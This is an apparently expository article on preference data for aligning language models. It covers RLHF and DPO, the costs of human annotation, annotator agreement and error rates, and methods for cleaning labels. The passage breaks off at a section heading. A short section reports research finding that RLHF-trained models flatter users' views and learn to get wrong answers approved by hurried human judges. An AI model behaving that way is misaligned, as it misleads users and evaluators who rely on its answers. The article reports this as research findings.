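# Human annotation and external-LLM labelling as sources of preference data for alignment: costs, errors and fit to the model being trained

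## What is preference data, and where do its responses and labels come from?

Preference data are records of which of two responses to a prompt a judge preferred. Each record, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, the two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Once a language model can produce fluent text, developers train it on these pairs to make its answers more helpful or less harmful.

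This training comes late in a model's development. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large amount of text, and a model with only that training continues a prompt instead of answering it. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned Llama 3.1 405B gives the right name, then continues with fragments of web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Lambert divides this further training, or post-training, into three kinds: instruction fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning on pairs, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Preference fine-tuning mostly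 shapes style and other qualities that people recognise in an answer but struggle to measure.

### Why collect comparisons?

In Lambert's illustration, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One response tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across. Both contain usable advice, and there is no single correct answer. The labeller, which may be a person or a model, picks one. "Chosen" therefore means only "better than the alternative shown", and a good preference pair can consist of two wrong answers if one is less wrong.

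Recognising good behaviour is easier than writing a program to score it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to express "a well-scrambled egg" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Demonstrations help only where a person can perform the task. The researchers therefore showed people two video clips of a simulated agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach an agent to do a backflip.

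People could also score each response from 1 to 5. Comparisons spare them from deciding what a 4 means, and Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give "in some domains". *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey of the method, says comparisons are convenient, but that labellers agree with one another no more often than when they give ratings. It also says that a single label on two long texts doesn't show why the labeller chose one over the other. The case for comparisons therefore rests on convenience and how well they fit the training methods below, not on greater reliability.

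In practice, labellers often do more than pick one of two responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses to a prompt for InstructGPT, an early assistant model. Each ranking yields between six and 36 pairs. Anthropic's early labellers used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that before training, developers often reduce rankings to a chosen and a rejected response and discard the size of the difference, so a hesitant preference is recorded in the same way as an emphatic one.

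### From comparisons to a reward

To train on these records, a developer needs a rule that connects "this response won" to some underlying quantity. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one response winning depends on the difference between the two rewards:

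$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings is used to predict who will win. As with Elo, only the gap matters, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the probabilities.

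The formula puts all responses to a prompt on one scale, so it cannot represent two groups of labellers who want different things. If 60% of labellers strongly prefer the first response and 40% strongly prefer the second, the fitted rewards come out close together, just as they would if every labeller were nearly indifferent.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses Bradley–Terry in a two-stage procedure. Its best-known early application to a general assistant is InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues began with a preliminary step, in which they fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written (about 13,000 prompts). Then came the two stages proper:

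1. They fitted a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, to the contractors' rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it gives the chosen response in each pair a higher score than the rejected one. Formally, it minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one.
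2. They let the language model write new responses to about 31,000 prompts, scored each with the reward model, and used a reinforcement-learning algorithm to make high-scoring responses more probable.

The second stage needs no new human labels because the reward model scores text that the labellers have not read. But a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted to, so the training objective subtracts a penalty that grows as the model being trained moves away from its starting point. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

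### Direct preference optimization

RLHF means training at least two models and sampling from one of them throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known mathematical fact: for any reward function, the model that best balances reward against the penalty has the form

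$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (normally a frozen copy of the model from before DPO), and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal model's probabilities are the reference model's, each scaled up or down according to reward.

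Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives a sum of two terms. One is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the ideal model's probability for the response and the reference model's. The other is $\beta \log Z(x)$. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the awkward second term is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the pairs:

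$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the target model, the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the dataset. The log-probability ratio $\rho(y)$ is positive if the target model gives the response more probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives less. Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta\,\rho(y)$ the implicit reward of a response. The expression inside the sigmoid is the implicit reward margin, which is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. It measures how much more the target model has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model.

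In this example, $\beta = 0.1$ and the target model is partway through training. The log-probability ratio between the target and reference models is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one (all logarithms here are natural). The target model therefore gives the chosen response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected response about a twentieth. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62, which is the probability that the target model, read as a preference model, assigns to the label in the data. The loss is $-\log 0.62$, or about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were 0, the modelled preference was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69, so training has reduced the loss on this pair.

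Two variations on the same numbers show properties that matter for data quality. First, ratios of −1 and −6 give the same margin and loss, even though the chosen response is now less probable than it was at the start. Lambert describes DPO as commonly lowering the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more. The probability they lose has to go to other text, which may not appear anywhere in the data.

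Second, suppose the labeller swapped the two responses by mistake. The margin becomes −0.5, the modelled preference 0.38 and the loss 0.97. DPO also weights each pair by how wrongly the target model orders it, and that weight rises from 0.38 under the original label to 0.62 under the swapped one. A wrong label on a pair that the model orders correctly therefore gets more weight in training than the correct label would.

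Lambert reports that reinforcement-learning methods slightly outperform DPO in several comparisons, but that developers of leading models still use DPO widely because it is much simpler. Both approaches use the same kind of preference pairs. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that RLHF uses the pairs to train a reward model, which then guides the target model, while DPO uses them to train the target model itself.

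### Who writes the responses, and who labels them

The DPO loss takes a pair of responses, whose probabilities training will change, and a label that marks one of them as preferred, written with the subscript $w$. Different people or machines can supply the responses and the label, but writing about preference data often fails to distinguish them. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises the research literature for this, because a gain credited to better annotation may come from better responses or a different set of prompts. *AIR* itself describes all the components of Anthropic's early dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues as human work, but the labelling screen that Lambert reproduces shows a person chatting with a model and choosing between two answers that the model wrote.

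Changing only the labels on a fixed set of response pairs can change how well the trained model performs, as Huang and Goyal (2025) found in *DCRM*. For each of 60,000 prompts, they took one response from Gemma-2-9B-IT and one from the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct. They labelled these pairs in two ways, once by marking whichever response a reward model scored higher as preferred, and once by always marking Gemma's as preferred. The reward model scored Gemma's response higher in roughly 70% of pairs, so the two sets of labels differed on about 30%. They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on each set and tested it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model judges chat answers against those of GPT-4. After a correction for length, the model won 20.0% of comparisons when trained on the reward model's labels and 10.3% when trained on the labels that always favoured Gemma, compared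 with 14.2% before training.

That gap was not consistent across models and benchmarks. For Llama-2-7B-Chat it was under one percentage point, and on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the blanket rule did slightly better for the 1B model. Any differences still came from the labels alone.

Crossing the two choices gives six combinations:

| Who wrote the responses | Human labels | External LLM labels | Target model labels |
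|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | InstructGPT comparisons | Tülu 3 preference data (in part) | Self-rewarding methods |
| Other models or people | HelpSteer3-Preference, reused for a new model | UltraFeedback | — |

An external LLM here is any language model other than the target, often a stronger one. UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged responses from a pool of models, made labelling by external LLMs popular. Tülu 3's data belongs in two rows of the table, because its developers mixed responses from the model they were training into a larger pool from other models. HelpSteer3-Preference is a set of human judgements released by NVIDIA, and its place in the table depends on who uses it. In self-rewarding methods, the target model both writes the responses and judges them. The combination in the empty cell is also possible, since a target model can rank two responses that it did not write.

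In some datasets, no person or model compares the responses. For the models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both released in 2025, the developers took every chosen response from Qwen 3 32B and every rejected one from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, so the label depended only on which model wrote the response. This is Huang and Goyal's blanket rule, but with a much wider gap in ability between the two models, which presumably makes the rule right far more often. In mathematics, a developer can use a checking program to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Reward models label a great deal of preference data, but they are trained on earlier labels, so their labels reflect the judgement of the people or models that supplied those.

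### On-policy and off-policy responses

Research on preference data borrows the term "policy" from reinforcement learning, where it means the model that chooses actions. On-policy responses are sampled from the current target model. Off-policy responses come from any other source, such as another model, a person, or an old public dataset. Both terms refer only to the source of the response, not to who labelled it. In InstructGPT's comparisons, for example, the responses were largely on-policy and humans labelled them.

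The same responses can be on-policy data for one model and off-policy data for another. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, used responses from aya-3B as on-policy data when training aya-3B and as off-policy data when training EuroLLM-9B.

The term "on-policy" is also used more loosely than its definition. Strictly, a response stops being on-policy as soon as training changes the model that wrote it, so keeping the data on-policy would mean generating and labelling new pairs throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) therefore counts responses from a recent checkpoint (a saved earlier version of the model) as on-policy, and describes the common compromise of generating one large batch before training starts. Lambert uses the term more broadly still, to include responses from the current family of models.

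The distinction matters because a model assigns higher probability to its own writing than to other models' writing. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) tested this on 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, comparing two responses from the target model with two from other sources. Every starting model in the study tended to assign higher probability to its own responses. Rafailov and colleagues had earlier outlined DPO as sampling both responses from the reference model, but they recognised that developers want to reuse public datasets of other models' responses. For that case, they proposed first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen responses, to bring it closer to the text it would learn from.

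Anyone who commissions preference data has to consider what each labeller costs and what errors it makes, whether the labeller is a contractor paid by the hour or a stronger language model accessed through an API. A less familiar question is whether either one suits the model being trained. An outside labeller judges responses by a standard formed without reference to that model, the responses are often text the model would seldom write, and everyone who later uses the dataset gets the same labels.

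## What does human annotation cost, and how far can its labels be trusted?

The cost of a human label depends on how much work the developer asks of the annotator. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more demanding procedures. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited more than 6,400 annotators for NVIDIA's dataset of 40,476 pairs. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for other languages.

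The guidelines told annotators to skip any prompt that contained personal data, needed knowledge from after July 2024, or asked for medical, legal or financial advice. Even a dataset with specialist annotators can therefore lack judgements on the subjects where a specialist would be most useful. For the remaining prompts, annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and wrote 50 to 250 words to justify each helpfulness rating. They then compared the two responses on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained their choice in another sentence or two. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use a language model. Three to five people did this independently for every pair.

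OpenAI's project for InstructGPT was smaller, and its researchers worked more closely with the labellers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well they recognised harmful text and how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. The researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. When a user asked for something harmful, the same careful labeller could therefore have given opposite labels at the two stages without making a mistake.

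Most projects also test their annotators. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, recruited native English speakers with a degree and an approval rating above 99% on Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. Fifty candidates each judged ten pairs in which one response was plainly better, and had to get at least nine right. The final team had 16 people.

### What a label costs

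Published prices cover very different amounts of work. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human preference pair at $1.30 to $1.55. They divided the $60,000 or more that Anthropic spent on crowdworkers for a 2022 dataset by the dataset's size, roughly 39,000 or 45,000 samples depending on the version. But the crowdworkers also wrote conversations designed to provoke harmful answers, so their pay covered more than comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues describe the figure as what a developer would plausibly pay, for labour only, to commission similar data today. Their pipeline for generating and labelling pairs with language models cost one to two cents a pair.

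*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large project to curate data for reward models, reports a lower cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair labelled by a trained annotator. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Time can therefore limit a project as much as money does.

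Hourly rates help to explain the differences between these figures. Annotators for *HREF* earned $16 an hour. At that rate, a one-minute comparison costs 27 cents and a five-minute comparison $1.33. *HREF* collected four labels for every pair, so each pair would cost four times as much. Simpler judgements cost less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Prolific workers paid £9 an hour labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at 8.3 cents each, though a comment is much shorter than two chatbot answers.

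Quality checks raise the real price of annotation, because a developer usually pays for work it then throws away. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret the word "they", crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples. Excluding unreliable workers, who still had to be paid, raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 per 100, more than the crowdworkers' initial price but less than their price after exclusions. The task was not preference labelling, but a preference project that screens its workers after paying them also pays for labels it can't use.

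Prices for experts are harder to establish. Wang and colleagues say that Scale AI set pay according to the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, but they give no rate. As a rough lower bound, three judgements on each of the 40,476 pairs, or about 121,000 in total, would cost $85,000 at $0.70 each, the top of the range in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The true cost was probably much higher, because these annotators wrote several paragraphs per pair, many had specialist qualifications, and the vendors collected further judgements that the researchers later discarded.

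Each additional label for a comparison costs as much as the first, so developers often collect only one. Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most of their comparisons, citing cost.

### How often annotators agree

When two people judge the same pairs, researchers can count how often they choose the same response. Two people picking at random would agree half the time.

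| Work | Who compared what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Separate contractors, hired without screening | 77.3% |
| *HREF* | 16 screened annotators, 11 types of task | 59.5–74.3%, depending on the task |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Two of the researchers, 50 pairs of chat answers | 80% |
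| Banerjee and colleagues | The same two, 50 pairs of summaries | 60% |

Banerjee and colleagues cite, for comparison, an agreement rate of 63% in Anthropic's early helpfulness data. Most of these rates lie between 60% and 80%, with no visible improvement since 2022. The responses have also changed in that time, and two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. Screening annotators doesn't guarantee agreement either, since OpenAI's unscreened contractors agreed with one another more often than its screened ones. The two figures from Banerjee and colleagues are based on 50 pairs each, so their margin of error is more than ten percentage points either way.

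Researchers often convert raw agreement into Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If chance gives 50%, then 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Banerjee and colleagues calculate kappas of 0.58 and 0.21 for the 80% and 60% in the table.

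Wang and colleagues report a far higher kappa, 0.89, but they calculated it differently. They used a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so two people who differ by one step on the scale count as nearly agreeing. They also removed the annotations that disagreed most before calculating it. For each pair, they kept the three scores closest to one another, dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them.

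Suppose five annotators give a pair of responses the scores −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first response. Filtering keeps the three closest scores, 1, 2 and 2, and their average rounds to 2, so the dataset records the second response as better. The two dropped scores came from people who preferred the first response, one of them strongly, and the three that remain nearly agree. Wang and colleagues name this filtering as one reason for the high kappa, along with strict recruitment and the removal of underperforming annotators. The kappa measures how consistent the finished dataset is, and is much less informative about how often two qualified people agree.

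### From agreement to an error rate

An agreement rate gives an error rate only with some assumptions. The simplest are that every pair has one right answer, that each annotator picks the wrong one with the same probability $e$, and that annotators err independently. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $A$ is

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

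With $A = 0.73$, roughly the agreement rate for InstructGPT's training labellers, $e$ is 0.16, so about one label in six is wrong. (The equation has a second solution, 0.84, which agreement alone cannot rule out, because annotators who were wrong 84% of the time would agree just as often.) At Anthropic's agreement rate of 63%, the error rate is 25%.

If three annotators vote and each errs independently with probability $e$, the majority is wrong with probability $3e^2(1-e) + e^3$. For $e = 0.16$ that is about 7%, so voting more than halves the error rate but triples the cost. At 63% agreement, voting lowers the error rate from 25% to 15%, which is hardly better than the 16% of a single annotator from the more consistent group.

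There are cheaper ways to use the same people. A third vote changes nothing if the first two agree, so a developer can ask for one only after a disagreement, and then needs 2.27 labels per pair on average for the same 7%. Or the developer can discard every pair on which two annotators disagree. With a budget of 1,000 labels, the choices look like this:

| Use of 1,000 labels | Pairs obtained | Wrong labels among them |
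|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 1,000 | about 160 |
| Majority of three | 333 | about 23 |
| Two labels, disagreements discarded | 365 | about 13 |

In theory, discarding disagreements gives more pairs and fewer errors than a three-way vote. No calculation on labels alone can determine whether 365 cleaner pairs train a better model than 1,000 noisier ones. All of these numbers also depend on assumptions that human annotators break in two ways.

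### Disagreement that is not error

If 84% of people prefer one response in every pair, 16% prefer the other, and everyone reports their preference accurately, two people chosen at random will agree 73% of the time. They will also agree 73% of the time if everyone has the same preference on 46% of pairs and people are evenly split on the rest. Collecting many votes on each pair would reveal the second case, because the votes would be unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on others. But no number of votes can distinguish a 16% error rate from a 16% minority with different tastes.

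Majority voting and discarding contested pairs can reduce labelling errors, but they do harm if annotators' preferences really differ. A majority vote drops the minority's preferences, and discarding contested pairs removes the examples that show where people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues raise the case of text that mainly affects a minority group, where a developer may want to give more weight to labellers from that group. A majority vote among a general pool would give those labellers little influence.

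The choice of labellers therefore matters. InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were only one of several influences on the model. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions, and the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, most of whom had joined through a waitlist that began with the company's own employees. The labellers could not see how a customer planned to use an answer. The model reflected the preferences of this group working under these instructions, and the researchers do not claim that it was the right group to consult.

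A larger pool does not automatically correct this. HelpSteer3-Preference drew on annotators from 77 countries and regions, but they did not all judge the same material. For general prompts, 85% of annotators were in the United States (57%), the United Kingdom (17%) or Canada (11%). The code annotators were spread more widely, with 25% in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. People outside these three English-speaking countries therefore had very little say in what makes a good answer to an everyday question, although they had a substantial say in which program was better. *HREF* recruited only from the same three countries.

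The choice of vendor may also affect the labels. Scale AI's annotators tended to choose "better" for one response or the other, while Translated's more often stayed near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, but they note that Translated's annotators worked on different and perhaps easier prompts, so the cause isn't clear. A developer who trains on the strength of each preference could mistake a contractor's habits for how strongly users feel.

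### Errors that annotators share

The assumption that annotators err independently also fails, because a response that misleads one annotator will often mislead the next for the same reason. An annotator with a minute to spend on a pair can see that an answer is long, fluent and confidently worded, but checking its claims could take an hour. Several hurried annotators can therefore choose the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like reliability. Letting annotators search for facts and having them rate correctness separately from verbosity, as NVIDIA's guidelines do, should reduce the problem but slow the work.

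Suppose that every annotator mislabels the same 10% of pairs, that annotators err independently on the rest, and that overall agreement is still 73%. The error rate of a three-way majority is then about 18%, instead of the 7% calculated earlier, and adding more annotators can never bring it below 10%. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two cases, because it is the same in both.

One such trap is agreement with the user. Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues looked for it in Anthropic's helpfulness data (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2024). They used a language model to describe how the responses in each pair differed, for example in truthfulness, tone, or agreement with the user's stated views. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the annotators' choices from those differences. Matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors.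 This association doesn't prove that agreement caused the choices, but a reward model trained on the data would still learn it, because reward models learn from associations.

Training then rewards the target model for mistakes that annotators miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues trained models with RLHF on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people a limited time to judge whether the answers were right. After the training, people approved more of the answers and were more likely to accept wrong ones, although the answers were correct no more often. The rate of such label errors changes as the target model learns which mistakes people miss, so a developer can't rely on a single measurement made at the start.

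### Training on unreliable comparisons

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested how shared errors affect DPO. The researchers needed labellers who made mistakes on tasks with known answers, so they began with small language models instead of people. In one setting, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote example solutions to school mathematics problems, which the researchers used for supervised fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model produced pairs of solutions, a classifier built from the small model chose between them, and the researchers ran DPO on those choices. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model, with database queries, and with a mixture of ordinary and unsafe instructions.

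Supervised fine-tuning worked fairly well, since the larger models became more accurate than the small ones they had imitated. DPO then added little or nothing. On the mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 35.9% after the first round of DPO to 34.1% after the fourth. DPO did improve the model when the researchers replaced the classifier with a perfect labeller, so the algorithm alone did not explain the earlier results.

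Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the penalty coefficient $\beta$. With a low $\beta$, the model moved far from its starting point and learned the labeller's mistakes. With a high $\beta$, the model avoided those mistakes but stayed too close to its starting point to correct the errors it had picked up from the examples. A low $\beta$ is therefore safe only when the labels are good, so bad labels restrict the model when it most needs to change.

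Their remedy, iterative label refinement, uses the same comparisons to repair the example answers. It works in rounds:

1. Split the example answers into two halves and fine-tune one model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half that it did not see.
3. Ask the labeller to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace at most 15% of the old answers, taking the cases in which the labeller was most confident.
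5. Fine-tune a fresh model on the revised set.

A wrong comparison now adds only one bad answer to a large dataset, and the next model starts afresh, so it does not inherit the last one's mistakes. The dataset improves overall as long as the labeller is right more than half the time. On the mathematics problems, accuracy rose to 38.5% in the third round, then fell to 37.9% in the fourth. Performance fell when the researchers replaced old answers without asking the labeller, so the comparisons were necessary even though they were unreliable.

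Ye and colleagues then had online workers write 1,000 answers to everyday instructions, spending one to two minutes on each. Other workers compared pairs of responses, taking 30 seconds to a minute per pair. This time DPO did improve the 70-billion-parameter model, quickly at first and then levelling off with a low $\beta$, and slowly with a high $\beta$. Label refinement still did better over the two rounds. Ye and colleagues observe that these results look most like their simulations with poor example answers and good comparisons, presumably because comparing two short answers is fairly easy even in a hurry.

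The evidence that DPO fails is well supported for small-model labellers on tasks with checkable answers, but only suggestive for human annotators. The human experiment used one task, two rounds and a GPT-4o judge, and none of its questions were beyond the annotators' ability. A harder task is needed to test whether human errors become as damaging as the small models' errors were.

### Losses that expect wrong labels

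A developer who knows that some labels are wrong can build that expectation into the training loss. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, assumes that each label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped, and mixes the two possibilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.16$, this loss is smallest when the target model, read as a preference model, gives the label a probability of 84%, which is an implicit reward margin of about 1.66. The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, while the cDPO loss rises again past this point. A related loss, rDPO, subtracts the term for the flipped label and rescales the result, so that the effect of random flips cancels out on average.

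Neither cDPO nor rDPO helped much in the mathematics experiment. After four rounds, plain DPO scored 34.1%, cDPO 35.3% and rDPO 33.9%, all below the 37.9% from label refinement. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because both losses use $\varepsilon$ in a way that assumes mistakes are spread randomly across the dataset. If annotators consistently favour the answer that flatters the user, their mistakes are systematic, and a loss that accounts only for the rate of flipped labels cannot distinguish them from a real preference.

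### Finding and removing bad labels

Cleaning tries to find the particular pairs that are unreliable. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods of doing so in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They cleaned four public datasets with each method, trained Llama 3 8B on the results with DPO, and scored its answers with a reward model that had played no part in the cleaning. The best method overall assembled a committee of six public reward models and flagged a pair whenever most of them scored the rejected response above the chosen one. The developer can then either remove the flagged pairs or flip their labels:

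| Dataset | Average reward, no cleaning | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the flagged pairs helped on all four datasets, while flipping their labels helped on one and did serious damage on another. This suggests that not all the flagged labels were reversed, because flipping keeps more data and should otherwise have worked at least as well as removal. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many began with a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without product data. Both responses to these prompts were generic or invented, so neither the original label nor the flipped one was worth learning from. Some other flagged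 pairs had correct labels, which flipping made wrong.

Poor prompts may account for more of the problem than annotators do. One method in the benchmark uses no labels and keeps only the 6,000 most complex prompts. On Anthropic's data, a GPT-4o judge rated the resulting model at least as good as one trained on the uncleaned data in 76% of comparisons, against 71% for the committee method. How much data to remove is less certain. For methods that require a fixed removal rate, Yeh and Li put the best rate at 20% to 30%, but their results vary a good deal between datasets.

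The benchmark provides little support for robust losses either. On uncleaned data, models trained with rDPO had a lower average reward than models trained with ordinary DPO on all four datasets. Cleaning the data first helped rDPO too, but it still did worse than ordinary DPO on uncleaned data.

These results have a weakness that Yeh and Li acknowledge in part. Nobody knows which labels in the four datasets are wrong, so the benchmark can't show how many good labels each method throws away. A committee of reward models flags human labels that disagree with its scores, but it can't distinguish careless labels from unusual but considered preferences. Another reward model then scores the outcome, and if it tends to score responses the way the committee does, it will favour a dataset from which dissenting labels have been removed. The gains are real by that measure, but it is less clear how far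 they would hold up with a varied group of human judges, since Yeh and Li's own human check covered only 50 examples.

Cleaning does not always fix a weak dataset. Banerjee and colleagues found that models trained on one widely used source of human preferences were much weaker than models trained on another, and that removing duplicates and restricting the data to one domain did not close the gap. Buying more data is no substitute for curating it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set hardly improved the reward model, whereas adding curated pairs brought steady gains.

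### Asking the users

Another response is to have a chatbot's users do the judging. They know what they meant by their own questions, and services such as ChatGPT occasionally show them two answers and ask which they prefer. These labels cost almost nothing and could come from a far wider group than any contractor's workforce. But users have no financial incentive to concentrate, and a company can't plant test questions in conversations that users control.

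Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careful ones. The service takes the two answers from different models, one of them stronger. Each user $j$ has an attentiveness $\eta_j$ between 0 (clicks at random) and 1 (always judges properly). If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, then user $j$ picks it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

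With $\mu = 0.74$, the value for one pair of models in the experiments, a user with attentiveness 0.98 would pick the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user with attentiveness 0.2 in about 27. Chance alone moves these counts by three or four, so 50 comparisons separate the two types fairly well but not perfectly. An algorithm uses only the choices of all users, not the prompts or answers, to estimate the mix of users, rank them by attentiveness, and drop the labels of the least attentive.

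Cai and Li tested this with 400 users who each made 50 comparisons. In one version, a fifth of the users were careless. Keeping the top 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate against the model it started from, from 63% to 67% on prompts from UltraFeedback and from 67% to 73% on prompts from HelpSteer3. With a different mix of users, the gains were six points on UltraFeedback and one point on HelpSteer3. When both answers came from the same model, attentive and careless users made the same choices on average, and filtering did not help.

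The experiments simulated users, with a reward model generating the careful choices and random numbers the careless ones. The results therefore show that the statistics work when people behave as the formula assumes, which real users may not do. The experiments also treat $\mu$ as known in advance and the same for everyone, and Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate it from a few dozen examples. With a single $\mu$ for everyone, an attentive user who prefers the weaker model's plainer style would have a record much like that of someone clicking at random, and the filter would discard their labels. Cai and Li propose grouping users by the kind of prompts they write, which accounts for differences in subject but not in taste. Users may also be more likely than contractors to favour an answer that agrees with the views in a prompt, because those views are their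 own.

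## How does an external language model label preferences, and what errors does it bring?

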